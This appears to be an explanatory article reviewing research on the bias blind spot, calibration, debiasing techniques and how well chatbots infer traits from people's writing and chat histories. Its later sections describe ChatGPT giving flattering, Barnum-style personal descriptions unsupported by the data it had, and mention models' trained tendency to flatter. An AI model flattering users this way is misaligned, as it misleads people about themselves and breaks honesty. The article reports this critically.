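# Can AI Help People Find Their Own Blind Spots and Biases?

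## What a blind spot is and how to tell whether AI has found one

People sometimes give an AI chatbot their old essays, work memos or a long chat history and ask it to point out flaws in their thinking that they have missed. Suppose a manager does this with three years of project plans, and the chatbot replies that she underestimates how long her own work will take and treats her colleagues' objections as reluctance to change. She finds the reply uncomfortable and rather impressive, but her reaction doesn't show whether it has helped her.

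The chatbot in this example runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. The manager is asking it to look for biases. In research on judgement, a bias is a systematic error, meaning one that goes in the same direction across many cases, so a single bad plan can't show one. Her estimates would be biased if nearly all her projects finished late, but inaccurate without being biased if projects finished two weeks late about as often as two weeks early.

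A blind spot is a bias, gap or pattern in a person's thinking that the person does not notice. The term covers more than bias. For example, a planner who never asks what a project will cost to maintain has a gap, even if nobody can measure the resulting error. But the person must be unaware of the problem for it to count as a blind spot. If a manager already knows that she runs late, a chatbot that points this out has found a bias but not a blind spot.

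### Why people miss their own biases

Psychologists use a similar phrase, the bias blind spot, more specifically for the tendency to see bias in other people more readily than in oneself. Pronin, Lin and Ross reported the first experiments on it in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). They gave 24 Stanford students short descriptions of eight well-documented biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming circumstances for failure. The descriptions used the neutral words "effect" and "tendency". On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75.

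Stanford students might reason better than the average American, so the researchers repeated the survey with 30 students from the next year's class, who compared themselves with their classmates. The gap narrowed, with students rating their own bias at 5.05 and their classmates' at 5.85, and it was clear for only four of the eight biases individually. In a third survey, 76 travellers waiting at San Francisco airport also rated themselves less biased than the people around them. They claimed this advantage mainly for biases that are hard to notice in oneself, and not for procrastination or fear of public speaking, which are easy to notice. Later replications with larger samples did find a gap for those two shortcomings, but it was smaller than the gap for biases.

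Besides asking about biases in the abstract, Pronin and her colleagues got people to display a bias and then asked them about it. In one experiment, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. The researchers then told them that 70 to 80% of people do this, and asked how the most objective measures available would rate them. Of the 79, only 24% said the measures would rate them lower than they had rated themselves. Another 63% stood by their ratings, and 13% thought they had been too modest.

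Some of those denials were probably correct, since some of the 79 surely were more dependable and less selfish than the average student. The experiment shows that too many people in the group denied the bias for all of them to be right, but it does not show which of them were wrong. A chatbot that tells a user about a common bias is in a similar position. The claim will be true of many users, but that does not show it is true of this one. The user's denial is not evidence either way, so the chatbot cannot treat it as proof of a blind spot.

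The last of the 2002 experiments directly compared how students judged bias in themselves and in someone else. Twenty pairs of students took a supposed test of social intelligence, and the experimenter told one randomly chosen member of each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the good score rated the test as more valid than the partner did. The experimenter then described this self-serving tendency and showed each student both scores and both ratings. On a 7-point scale, students in those 15 pairs thought the partner's score had influenced the partner's rating (4.30) more than their own score had influenced theirs (3.57). When asked whether the ratings reflected a "self-protective" tendency, the students' answers showed a smaller difference, which could be due to chance.

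People can spot biases in a partner that they miss in themselves. Pronin (2006), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, attributes much of this to the kind of evidence people use. To find out whether they are biased, people look inward for a biased motive. Most biases operate without awareness, so people find no such motive and take that as a sign of objectivity. They cannot look inside anyone else, so they judge others by behaviour, where bias can be seen. Pronin also attributes the difference to people's wish to think well of themselves and their assumption that they see the world as it is, which makes the views of anyone who disagrees seem distorted.

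Pronin (2009) named the misplaced trust in looking inward in a chapter called *The Introspection Illusion*. The chapter illustrates it with an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson published in 1977. Students watched an interview with a university instructor who had an unfamiliar foreign accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his accent more pleasant, but the students did not realise that his manner had affected their opinion of it. They confidently claimed the opposite, that the accent had made them like or dislike him.

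If this account is right, an LLM might help because it has no access to the manager's good intentions and must work from the plans she wrote. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024) found that people see more of their biases in algorithms than in themselves, so they may also find bias easier to admit when it appears in something else. But much depends on whether the user gives the model a record of behaviour, such as dated plans with a note of when each project finished. If she instead explains how carefully she weighs objections, she is giving it her introspection, and a model that accepts this will repeat her view of herself.

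A later study gives Pronin's introspective account only weak support. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) tested 1,057 people on 18 biases and found the gap between self and others on every one. In the second of their two experiments, they also asked 404 people how they had arrived at their ratings. These people said they had relied more on how people generally behave than on introspection, both when rating others and, by a smaller margin, when rating themselves. Greater reliance on introspection in judging oneself accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the size of the blind spot. However, the measure depends on people's reports of their own mental processes, and if Pronin is right, people are bad at reporting these.

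Mandel and colleagues prefer a more mundane explanation. Participants read in the questionnaire that psychologists have observed a certain tendency in people generally, and then rate how far the average respondent shows it. A high rating for others repeats what they have just read, but the description contains no information about them in particular. In the first experiment, 74% of participants rated others above the middle of the scale, while 50% rated themselves above it. The students in Pronin's first survey also rated one of their parents, and judged the parent about as susceptible as themselves. People may see less bias in anyone they know well, not only in themselves.

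This probably means that the surveys overstate the gap. The social intelligence experiment is harder to explain this way, because both students in a pair saw the same description and scores, but its result rests on 30 people and one of two questions. The accent experiment, which did not compare self with others, showed people misidentifying the cause of a judgement they had just made. That is enough to show that blind spots exist, whatever the size of the gap.

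### Whether ability protects against it

West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) tested whether clever or reflective people have smaller blind spots. Participants read descriptions of biases known from laboratory studies, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls a person's estimate towards it. They then rated how prone they were to each bias, and how prone an average person or fellow student was. The researchers treated the gap between the two ratings as the blind spot and compared it with several measures of "cognitive sophistication", including self-reported scores on the SAT (the American college admission test) and a short test of the ability to override a tempting wrong answer. On every measure, higher scorers had slightly larger blind spots. The size of a person's blind spot was generally unrelated to how much bias they showed on the actual tasks, so the higher scorers' more favourable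 view of themselves was not justified.

Mandel and colleagues, using an ability test instead of self-reported scores, also found that abler people had a larger bias blind spot. The correlation was small, at 0.20 in both experiments. In the first experiment, abler people rated themselves as less biased, while in the second they rated others as more biased. In 2015, another team using a different set of biases found no relation with verbal SAT scores and a slight one in the opposite direction with math scores. The evidence supports the claim that ability doesn't protect people from the bias blind spot, but offers little support for the stronger claim that ability makes it worse.

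The evidence gives even less support to the popular claim that clever people are more biased. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a reader's post on the forum LessWrong, objects to a magazine piece that drew this conclusion from the 2012 work, and points out that West and colleagues themselves describe most biases as weaker in people of higher ability. Mandel and colleagues found the same for three of the six biases they measured directly. An able person may well make fewer errors but be no better at noticing the ones that remain.

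Professional experience doesn't seem to protect people from blind spots either. Ecologists surveyed in *Biases in ecological research* rated the risk of bias in their own studies much lower than the risk in other people's work in the same field, and the difference was twice as large among senior scientists as among those early in their careers. Senior scientists may run less biased studies, which a survey of opinions can't rule out. But a user's expertise is not a reason to trust their judgment of whether a chatbot has described them correctly.

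### Measuring error in confidence

Misplaced confidence is among the easiest biases to check because it can be measured numerically. Calibration is the match between a person's stated confidence and how often they are right. A well-calibrated person who says they are "90% sure" of many things is right about nine in ten of them. Overconfidence is the amount by which a person's average stated confidence exceeds the share of their answers that are right.

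Suppose the manager makes 100 claims at 90% confidence, and 75 of them prove right. Her overconfidence is 90 minus 75, or 15 percentage points. Overconfidence raises her Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Each of her 75 correct claims adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, to the total, and each of the 25 wrong ones adds (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. The total is 0.75 + 20.25 = 21, and dividing by 100 claims gives a Brier score of 0.21.

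If she had said 75% every time, the penalty would have been 0.0625 for each correct claim and 0.5625 for each wrong one, for an average score of 0.1875. The improvement of 0.0225 is the square of her 15-point overconfidence (0.15²). She would have improved her score without learning anything new about any of the claims.

The remaining 0.1875 comes from her inability to tell her good claims from her bad ones. She could reduce it only by giving higher probabilities to the claims that turn out right than to those that turn out wrong. So a person can become better calibrated by lowering every number a little, which is a real but smaller gain than learning which of their beliefs are mistaken. The Brier score improves in both cases, so it helps to report overconfidence alongside it.

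### Four tests for a finding

An AI's help with a blind spot counts as reliable only if the finding is true, the person takes it into account, their judgement improves, and the improvement lasts.

The first test is whether the chatbot's claims are true. Comparing the manager's plans with her projects' finish dates could settle whether she underestimates how long her own work takes. But most people underestimate how long tasks take, so the informative part of the claim is the implication that she does this more for her own work than for work she gives to others. The remark about her colleagues is harder to check, because someone would have to judge which objections were sound, preferably without knowing what the chatbot had written.

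A true finding helps only if the person accepts the specific claim and uses it in a later judgement, for instance by checking a new estimate against how long similar work took. Pronin's review reports that warning people about a bias has had only limited success. Teaching people how little introspection reveals did stop them from seeing themselves as less biased than others, but Pronin left open whether people who admit a bias in this way then correct for it.

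The correction then has to improve her judgement. A manager who responds to the criticism by adding three months to every plan may make her estimates less accurate. Her new estimates need to be closer to the actual dates, or her Brier score needs to fall. Her results should also be compared with those of similar people who received no such help, because estimates can improve with practice alone.

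Her estimates some weeks or months later, when she plans a project without the chatbot, would show whether the improvement lasts. If they are good only when she consults it, the chatbot is useful but she still has the same bias. That is enough for some purposes, but it is a different benefit from learning something about herself.

None of these results guarantees the others. People can accept a false description of themselves, and they can improve for reasons unrelated to the description, such as slowing down because someone is watching.

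People most often say "it felt insightful" after such an exchange, but that feeling doesn't satisfy any of the four tests. It does not show that the finding is true, because people readily accept vague, widely applicable descriptions as accurate accounts of themselves (the Barnum effect), and because the sense of having understood one's own mind is the same kind of evidence that misled the students in the accent experiment. It does not show take-up, since a person can be fascinated by a criticism and still plan the next project exactly as before. The feeling occurs at the time of reading, so it also can't show whether later judgements came closer to the facts or whether any effect lasted through the following month. A feeling that the chatbot got everything wrong is no better as evidence. In the manager's case, the finish dates of her next ten projects would be better evidence than either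 feeling.

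## What reduced bias before chatbots

Psychologists were trying to reduce bias in human judgement, which they call debiasing, decades before people could ask a chatbot for help. People who ask a chatbot to argue against their plans, or to quiz them and correct their answers, are using methods that researchers first tried with printed booklets, videos and computer games. Those experiments give some idea of how much these methods can help, and in a few of them the methods did harm.

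### Listing reasons against one's own answer

The manager who was right about 75% of her "90% sure" claims is fairly typical. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) cited the same figure for people in earlier laboratory studies. The researchers suspected that people settle on an answer and then think mainly of evidence for it, so their confidence reflects only one side of the case.

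To test this, they recruited 73 people through the student newspaper at the University of Oregon. The general knowledge questions had two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, participants chose an answer and stated the probability, from 50 to 100%, that it was right. For ten more, they first filled in a grid with every reason they could find for and against each answer, and rated how strong each reason was.

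Among the 68 people who gave usable answers, overconfidence fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8, and the Brier score improved from 0.246 to 0.209. Average confidence dropped from 72.0% to 69.7%, while the share of correct answers rose from 62.9% to 66.9%. The rise in correct answers accounts for most of the fall in overconfidence, but it could be due to chance and is less reliable than the drop in confidence.

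A second experiment, with 200 people, tested which part of the exercise mattered. Participants chose an answer, wrote down one or two reasons, and then stated their confidence. One group wrote a reason supporting their answer, another wrote a reason contradicting it, and the rest wrote one of each. Everyone also answered a set of questions without writing reasons. In the results below, calibration error is the average squared gap between people's stated confidence and the share of answers they got right at that level of confidence.

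| What people wrote | People analysed | Overconfidence without the task → with it (percentage points) | Calibration error without the task → with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 68 | 9.1 → 2.8 | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| One supporting reason | 66 | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One contradicting reason | 55 | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One reason of each kind | 68 | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

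Koriat and colleagues conclude that only the contradicting reason helped, because the contradicting group was the only one of three in the second experiment to improve its calibration by more than chance would easily explain. That conclusion is slightly too strong. Calibration error fell by the same amount, 0.006, in the group that wrote one reason of each kind, and the contradicting group's 2.2-point fall in overconfidence was within the range of chance. It is clearer that a supporting reason did almost nothing, presumably because people already had one in mind.

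Participants found it hard to argue against themselves. Eleven of the 66 people in the contradicting group wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. The researchers left these 11 out of the main analysis, but the result held when they were included. People who wrote one reason of each kind often wrote an objection that only qualified their supporting reason.

The reasons people wrote in the first experiment also show a limit of the exercise. Confidence rose with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, with a correlation of 0.66, but was unrelated to the strength of the reasons against it. So people who listed objections became less confident in general, but not especially doubtful where their objections were strong. The dependable gain was the kind that comes from lowering every confidence rating a little. The measured improvement in how well people separated their right answers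 from their wrong ones could have been chance.

Some of the overconfidence in such experiments may come from the questions. *Confidence in judgment* (Harvey, 1997) reviews the argument that experimenters pick unrepresentative questions, and concludes that some overconfidence remains after researchers correct for this. The Oregon set included two-option questions that only about a third of people had answered correctly in an earlier study, which is worse than guessing. Someone misled by a trick question isn't necessarily overconfident about her own work, so the 9-point starting figure is a poor guide to how much bias a method could remove elsewhere.

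### Why a specific task works where a warning fails

"Consider the opposite" is the instruction to think of reasons why one's present view might be wrong. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared it with a plain request for fairness in *Considering the Opposite*, which gave the technique its name and reported two experiments with 150 participants. In one, people with firm views on the death penalty read research about whether it deters murder. Such people usually rate a study more highly when it supports their side. The researchers told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had supported the other side.

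The second instruction reduced the bias more. It also did so in the other experiment, where people testing an impression of someone's personality tended to look for confirming evidence. Materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable had a similar effect, even without an instruction to consider it.

Asking people to be fair probably fails because they think they already are, as Pronin's account of introspection would predict. Asking someone how she would have rated the same study if it had found the opposite result gives her a second judgement to compare with the first. If the two differ, she has found a discrepancy that looking for bad intentions would not have revealed.

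People who are warned about a bias also don't learn how much to correct for it. A manager who learns that people underestimate how long their work takes knows she should add time, but not whether to add a week or three months. If she has to write down how this project could run late, she may remember that the supplier missed two deadlines last year, which gives her a basis for estimating how much time to add.

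Effort alone does not explain the benefit. In the Oregon experiment, writing a supporting reason also took effort, but it did not help. Koriat and colleagues point to a parallel with hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. Earlier researchers had warned people about this bias and urged them to try harder, without success. The bias fell greatly when they instead had people write a short explanation of how the other outcome could have happened.

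The technique has also worked on experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked experts in a real-world setting to list arguments against a number they had just heard, which reduced the number's influence on their estimates.

None of these methods requires diagnosing the person first. The experimenters gave everyone the same instruction, whether or not they were biased, so they never had to show that a claim about any individual was true. A chatbot could likewise ask the manager for a reason her plan might slip, instead of telling her that her plans tend to slip. She would learn less about herself, but the chatbot would make fewer claims about her that could be wrong.

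### When asking for more reasons backfires

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that listing ten counter-reasons worked less well than listing two. Students in the study read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some also learned who had won, and then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won.

The more complete of the two experiments had 79 students. Those who did not know the outcome gave the side they were asked about a 48% chance of winning. Those who knew the outcome, and were asked what they would have predicted without knowing it, gave the actual winner 58%, which is ordinary hindsight bias. The estimate was 54% among students who first listed two ways the loser could have won, but 68% among those asked to list ten. Asking for ten roughly doubled the bias instead of reducing it.

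Sanna and his colleagues explain this by distinguishing what comes to mind from how easily it comes. Suppose the manager tries to write down ten reasons why a project might finish late. She thinks of two immediately, but by the sixth she is struggling, and the seventh is weak. She now has more reasons than she started with, but she takes the difficulty of finding them as a sign that there cannot be many. If that impression affects her more than the list does, she ends up more confident in her plan than before.

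The students' ratings fit this explanation. Those asked for ten thoughts produced 8.8 on average and gave the task a median difficulty of 6 on a 7-point scale, compared with 3 for those asked for two. Students who found the task harder also tended to think the outcome was more inevitable, with a correlation of 0.78.

Sanna and Schwarz (2003), in *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, tested the inference more directly by having people list 4 or 12 ways a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have gone differently. Listing 12 again increased hindsight bias, except when people attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, in which case the longer list tended to reduce the bias. Listing 12 was equally hard in both cases, so the effect of the difficulty must depend on what people think it means.

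This does not contradict the Oregon result. Participants there could stop when they ran out of ideas, and they gave only about three reasons per question, counting both sides and both answers. But the war experiments only weakly support short lists, and there is much better evidence that listing ten thoughts is too many than that listing two is enough. Students who listed two thoughts averaged only 4 points below those who knew the outcome and listed nothing, and with about 20 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

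### If a machine supplies the reasons

A chatbot can write ten objections to the manager's plan in a few seconds. Because she doesn't struggle to find them herself, there is no struggle for her to misinterpret, so this particular backfire should disappear.

The effort may have been useful, though. When the manager searches her own memory, she finds objections she already believes and that fit the project, such as the supplier's missed deadlines. A model given only the plan has no information about the supplier and may offer objections that would suit any project. Persuasion researchers have also long held that people find arguments more convincing when they come up with the arguments themselves. If the Oregon exercise worked because people recalled things they knew but had ignored, reading a list might not remind them of most of those things.

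If a person who knows her subject well cannot think of a serious objection to her plan, the plan may be sound. A chatbot will produce ten objections to a sound plan about as readily as to a bad one, so she can't judge the plan by the number of objections. She has to judge each objection separately, but people in the Oregon experiment paid no attention to the strength of the counter-reasons, even when they had written them.

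Neither Koriat and colleagues nor Sanna and colleagues included a group that read counter-reasons written by someone else, so their experiments cannot separate the benefit of having the reasons from the benefit of thinking of them. The closest comparison is a 1990s experiment on attitudes to public transport, in which some participants listed three or seven arguments and others only read the lists. Participants who wrote seven arguments were swayed less than those who wrote three, but participants who read seven were swayed more than those who read three.

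That supports the idea that the backfire goes away when someone else writes the counterarguments. But the experiment measured how far opinions about public transport moved, and there was no correct opinion to compare them with. Counterarguments could just as well move a reader away from a correct belief. We would need experiments with AI-written counterarguments to find out whether they leave people with more accurate beliefs.

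### Averaging a first estimate with an opposed one

When estimating a number, people can use an opposing view without deciding which view is right. They make one estimate, assume it is wrong, make another based on different assumptions, and average the two. *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) calls this dialectical bootstrapping.

Suppose a project will take 100 days. The manager first estimates 90, then imagines that she has overlooked something and estimates 120. Her first estimate is off by 10 days and her second by 20, but their average, 105, is off by only 5 because the two errors are in opposite directions and partly cancel.

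Averaging can help even when the second estimate is worse than the first. If the true value is 100 and the first estimate is 90, the average is closer to the truth whenever the second estimate falls between 90 and 130. At 130 the average is 110, which is as far off as the original 90. In general, a second estimate on the opposite side of the truth helps if its error is less than three times the first. A second estimate on the same side has to be closer to the truth than the first, so an estimate of 80 would make the average worse than the original 90.

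Herzog and Hertwig tried the method on 101 students at the University of Basel, who estimated the dates of 40 historical events. Half then followed a version of "consider the opposite" that told them to assume their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it had been too high or too low, and estimate again. The other half simply made a second estimate. Averaging each person's two estimates reduced error by 4.1 percentage points in the first group and 0.3 in the second. About a quarter of the first group became less accurate.

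The instruction's apparent advantage depends on how it is measured. White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the same data and found that people who simply estimated again repeated their first answer 20% of the time, compared with about 1% for people given the instruction. A repeated answer produces a gain of zero. Herzog and Hertwig had used each person's median gain across the 40 questions, which was zero for 29 of the 51 people without the instruction, even though they had improved on some questions. White and Antonakis instead compared each person's median error before and after averaging, and found that it fell by 5.1 years in both groups.

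*The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig's (2013) reply, accepts that the advantage depends on the measure. They defend their measure by arguing that people really are reluctant to change an answer and that the instruction overcomes this reluctance. That is a fair point about psychology, but a person who just wants a better estimate would care about the error in years, and the instruction produced no extra reduction in that error.

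The simpler finding, that averaging two guesses from the same person helps a little, held up in a large preregistered replication by Steegen and colleagues (2014). The usual explanation is that each guess contains some random error, and averaging cancels part of it.

Even this gain can vanish if people are asked, before their second guess, whether their first was too high or too low. Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, ran nine preregistered studies with 8,465 participants, who estimated such things as the share of survey respondents preferring politics to sports. They asked some participants this question, which made them more likely to go further in the direction they had already taken. Someone who had first said 30%, for example, would be more likely to say 20% than to move towards the middle.

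Asking people whether their first estimate was too high or too low made averaging their two estimates less helpful, and sometimes harmful, for most questions, where the right answer was not extreme. For questions with extreme answers, it made averaging more helpful. The opposing instruction from Basel includes the same step, which may be one reason it is hard to show that the instruction helps. A chatbot that asks "do you think you were too high or too low?" could make a second estimate less useful than it would have been without the question.

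Some people who apply the method to AI have overlooked this dispute. *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) borrows the idea from human debiasing and asks chatbots the question in its title after they answer, which led ChatGPT to point out stereotypes and missing evidence in its own replies. Hills supports the method by citing the Basel experiment as showing an improvement of about an order of magnitude over a plain second guess. That figure is the ratio of 4.1 to 0.3, and it disappears when the error is measured in years.

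In the Basel data, averaging a student's first estimate with that of another randomly chosen student reduced error by 7.1 points, compared with 4.1 for arguing with oneself. Other people's errors are less like one's own, so they cancel out more often. A chatbot's estimate could help in the same way, provided the chatbot generates it before the user shares their own.

### Training that lasts beyond the session

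All of these exercises apply to one judgement at a time, and people have to remember to use them again for the next. Training is meant to remove that need, but its early results were poor. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) describes many cases in which people learned to judge well in one field without improving in others. Weather forecasters, for instance, are well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge.

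Morewedge and colleagues tested two short forms of training in two experiments funded by a US intelligence research agency. Each experiment targeted three biases. One covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already thinks), and the habit of explaining people's behaviour by their character when their situation explains it better. The other covered anchoring, judging probability by resemblance to a typical case, and assuming others think as one does.

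Some participants watched a roughly 30-minute video that explained the biases and how to counter them. Others played a detective-style computer game for about an hour. The game led players into biased decisions, then showed each player how biased their decisions had been and gave them practice problems. Participants took a bias test before the training, right after it, and again 8 or 12 weeks later.

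The games reduced measured bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% at the later test. The videos reduced it by at least 19% both times. These percentages compare people with their own scores before training, so part of the change may come from having already taken a similar test. The games also took twice as long as the videos and added both practice and personal feedback, so the experiments don't show how much the feedback contributed. The games could give accurate feedback because their designers knew the right answer to every problem, whereas a chatbot commenting on someone's old essays usually has no answer key.

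Training has also improved predictions about real events. In a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that a module lasting under an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with untrained forecasters. For the manager, whose score was 0.21, an 11% improvement would be about as much as she could gain by eliminating her overconfidence. But tournament forecasters know that someone is scoring them, which gives them a reason to remember what they learned.

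Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, examined what people do when nothing reminds them of the training. Graduate business students at HEC Paris signed up for sessions with one of the games. During the same weeks, a different teacher gave them a case to solve in an ordinary class, without mentioning the game. Only some students happened to have played the game by then.

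The case put each student in charge of a racing team that had to decide whether to compete on a cold day. The researchers adapted it from the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The financial arguments favoured racing, and a graph of past engine failures seemed to show no clear link with temperature. Students had to compare it with a second graph, of races without failures, to see that the engine would almost certainly fail. Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained students.

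That is a drop of 13.4 percentage points, or about 19% of the untrained rate, although the paper's abstract reports a 29% reduction. Most trained students still made the wrong choice. Students who had played the game were also somewhat less confident in their decisions and showed a smaller bias blind spot on a questionnaire afterwards.

Because the students picked their own sessions, more careful people may have trained earlier. The trained students did score slightly higher on a short test of reflective thinking, though the training itself could have caused that. Sellier and colleagues therefore looked only at the 94 students who trained within three days before or after the case, since they should be more alike. The gap was larger in this group, with 48.0% of those who had already trained choosing to race, compared with 72.7% of those who had not. This makes self-selection a less likely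 explanation, though random assignment would have dealt with it better.

The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Among students who had trained up to 11 days before the case, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had trained about six or seven weeks before. The researchers found no significant difference and took this as a sign that the effect lasted. But the second group had only 57 people, and its 63.2% is not clearly different from the untrained students' 72.2% either, so much of the effect may have worn off. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* also notes that the result comes from a single field experiment, and that nobody yet knows why training with this game carried over to a new problem when most earlier training had not.

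## Looking for blind spots in a person's writing and chat history

A chatbot that looks for blind spots in someone's old essays or conversations has to infer how the person thinks from whatever text it receives, because it lacks the answer key that a debiasing game has.

Many people first tried looking for blind spots in their chat history in October 2024, after the writer Tom Morgan posted a prompt for ChatGPT. It asked ChatGPT to draw on all its interactions with the user and name one thing that the user might not know about themselves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reposted it with the words "love this". TechRadar's *New ChatGPT prompt goes viral with Sam Altman’s approval* quotes one Reddit user who called the reply "the best thing anyone has ever said about me" and another who reported crying.

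### What the model receives and what it returns

The programmer Simon Willison (2024) explained in *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope* that ChatGPT had not been learning about its user all along, contrary to the prompt's premise. At the time, it had only three sources of information about a user: the current conversation, any instructions the user had entered in the settings, and a "memory" of short notes saved from earlier chats. The software pasted these notes into each new conversation, but ChatGPT could not go back to the earlier chats.

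Willison usually kept the memory feature off, so ChatGPT had only a few notes about him. They said that he programmed in Python on a Mac, did some public speaking and consulting, had several open-source projects, and was setting up a test site for one of them. From these notes, ChatGPT wrote a paragraph praising his gift for combining efficiency with creativity and describing his tools as "both technically robust and unexpectedly resourceful". Nothing in the notes showed whether his tools were robust.

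OpenAI has since let ChatGPT draw on past conversations as well as saved notes, and users can paste in whole documents. But the procedure is the same. Software selects some text, and the model generates a description that plausibly fits it. The user, who rarely knows which text the software selected, reads the description as a finding about herself.

The notes ChatGPT saves about its users mostly repeat what the users have said. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 notes from the ChatGPT histories of people who had donated their data. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the notes without an explicit request. About half had psychological content, such as a user's fear of failure in career decisions, and most of these recorded something the user wanted. Of all the notes, 84% were directly grounded in what the user had said. That is good for accuracy, but a profile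 based on such notes will consist largely of the user's own account of herself.

Tools that process whole conversations have to be selective too. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes a research tool that infers people's personality, habits, relationships and goals from their ChatGPT history. To limit cost and waiting time, it uses only the 100 most recent conversations and at most four of the user's messages from each, taken from the beginning and end. It therefore draws on at most 400 messages, even for a person with thousands of conversations. It would miss a habit that such a person showed two years ago, or only in the middle of long conversations.

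Other evidence is missing from the text. The manager's plans show how long she expected her projects to take, but not when they finished, unless she adds the dates. They also leave out what her colleagues said in meetings and what she decided without writing anything down. Chat histories are skewed toward problems, because that is when people tend to consult a chatbot. If the manager asks for help only with difficult staff, her history will make her look preoccupied with conflict.

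*AI and My Values* (2026) asked 20 people whether they would know a stranger quite well after reading all of that stranger's private messages. Eight said yes, but some of them added that messages lack tone and body language, or that much depends on whom the person is writing to. People may be more candid or more businesslike with a chatbot than with another person.

### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

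Willison attributed the viral prompt's success to the Barnum effect. The classic demonstration is a classroom experiment that the psychologist Bertram Forer published in 1949. Forer gave 39 students a personality test and promised each an individual description based on the results. A week later he gave them all the same 13 statements, most of them taken from an astrology book. These included statements that the student had a great need to be liked and was sociable at some times and reserved at others. On average, the students rated the description's accuracy at about 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5.

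The second of those statements covers both possibilities, so it can hardly be wrong. ChatGPT similarly told one of the Reddit users TechRadar quotes that they seemed to want control and also to let go of it. The user called this profound and said they had never thought about it that way.

Barnum statements are hard to catch because they are often true. When the chatbot writes that the manager underestimates how long her work takes, she learns something about herself only if it would have written something different about someone else.

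Harsh replies can be just as generic. Some users tried to get around models' trained tendency to flatter by asking ChatGPT to "roast" them. One got a reply about half-finished projects, abandoned goals and always starting on Monday, which would fit a large part of the population.

### How closely trait ratings match questionnaires

Most research on what a model can infer about a writer concerns personality traits, not biases. Researchers ask the model to rate people on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and compare its ratings with the people's own questionnaire answers. They usually report a correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of scores line up perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

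In *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well four models could infer personality from interviews. They collected interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent experiences, and analysed the 518 with complete questionnaires. The highest correlation between any model's ratings and the questionnaire answers was 0.27, for the single item "tends to be lazy". For a whole trait, the highest was 0.25.

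A correlation of 0.27 means the model's ratings account for about 7% of the variation in people's answers (0.27 squared). If you picked two people at random and used the ratings to guess which of them scored higher on the questionnaire, you would be right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This assumes the scores follow the usual bell curve.

The ratings were nevertheless very consistent. One model, run three times on the interviews of 50 people, gave nearly the same trait scores each time. Different models also agreed with each other on whole traits far more than any of them agreed with the people they were rating, at least when asked for scores without step-by-step reasoning. So a user who repeats the question or asks another chatbot may get the same answer even if it is wrong.

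In an interview, one participant described a week full of recruitment events, group activities and time with friends. A model rated their extraversion at 4.5 out of 5, but their own answers put it at 2.0. The researchers think the model mistook one busy week for a lasting trait. Longer transcripts did not solve the problem. Correlations rose when the model was given 1,000 words instead of 100, but rose no further with the full interview, which averaged nearly 3,000 words.

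Two newer studies got much better results from ordinary commercial models. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven LLMs score personality from recordings of people's spontaneous thoughts and daily video diaries. The scores matched people's self-reports about as well as acquaintances' ratings had in earlier research, or better. They also predicted people's daily behaviour and mental health. Averaging several models' scores worked best.

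In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) rated more troublesome tendencies, such as negative emotion, impulsiveness and hostility, from the diaries of 108 people, who each recorded about 15 entries of roughly one minute. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.42 with self-reports, and all of them were also related to clinical interviewers' findings.

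These diaries came to about 1,800 words per person, fewer than the average interview in the study by Zhu and colleagues. They were spread over two weeks or more, so one unusual day counted for less, which may be part of the explanation. But people also filled in their questionnaires on the same days they recorded the diaries, which makes agreement easier. The studies also used different prompts and models, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

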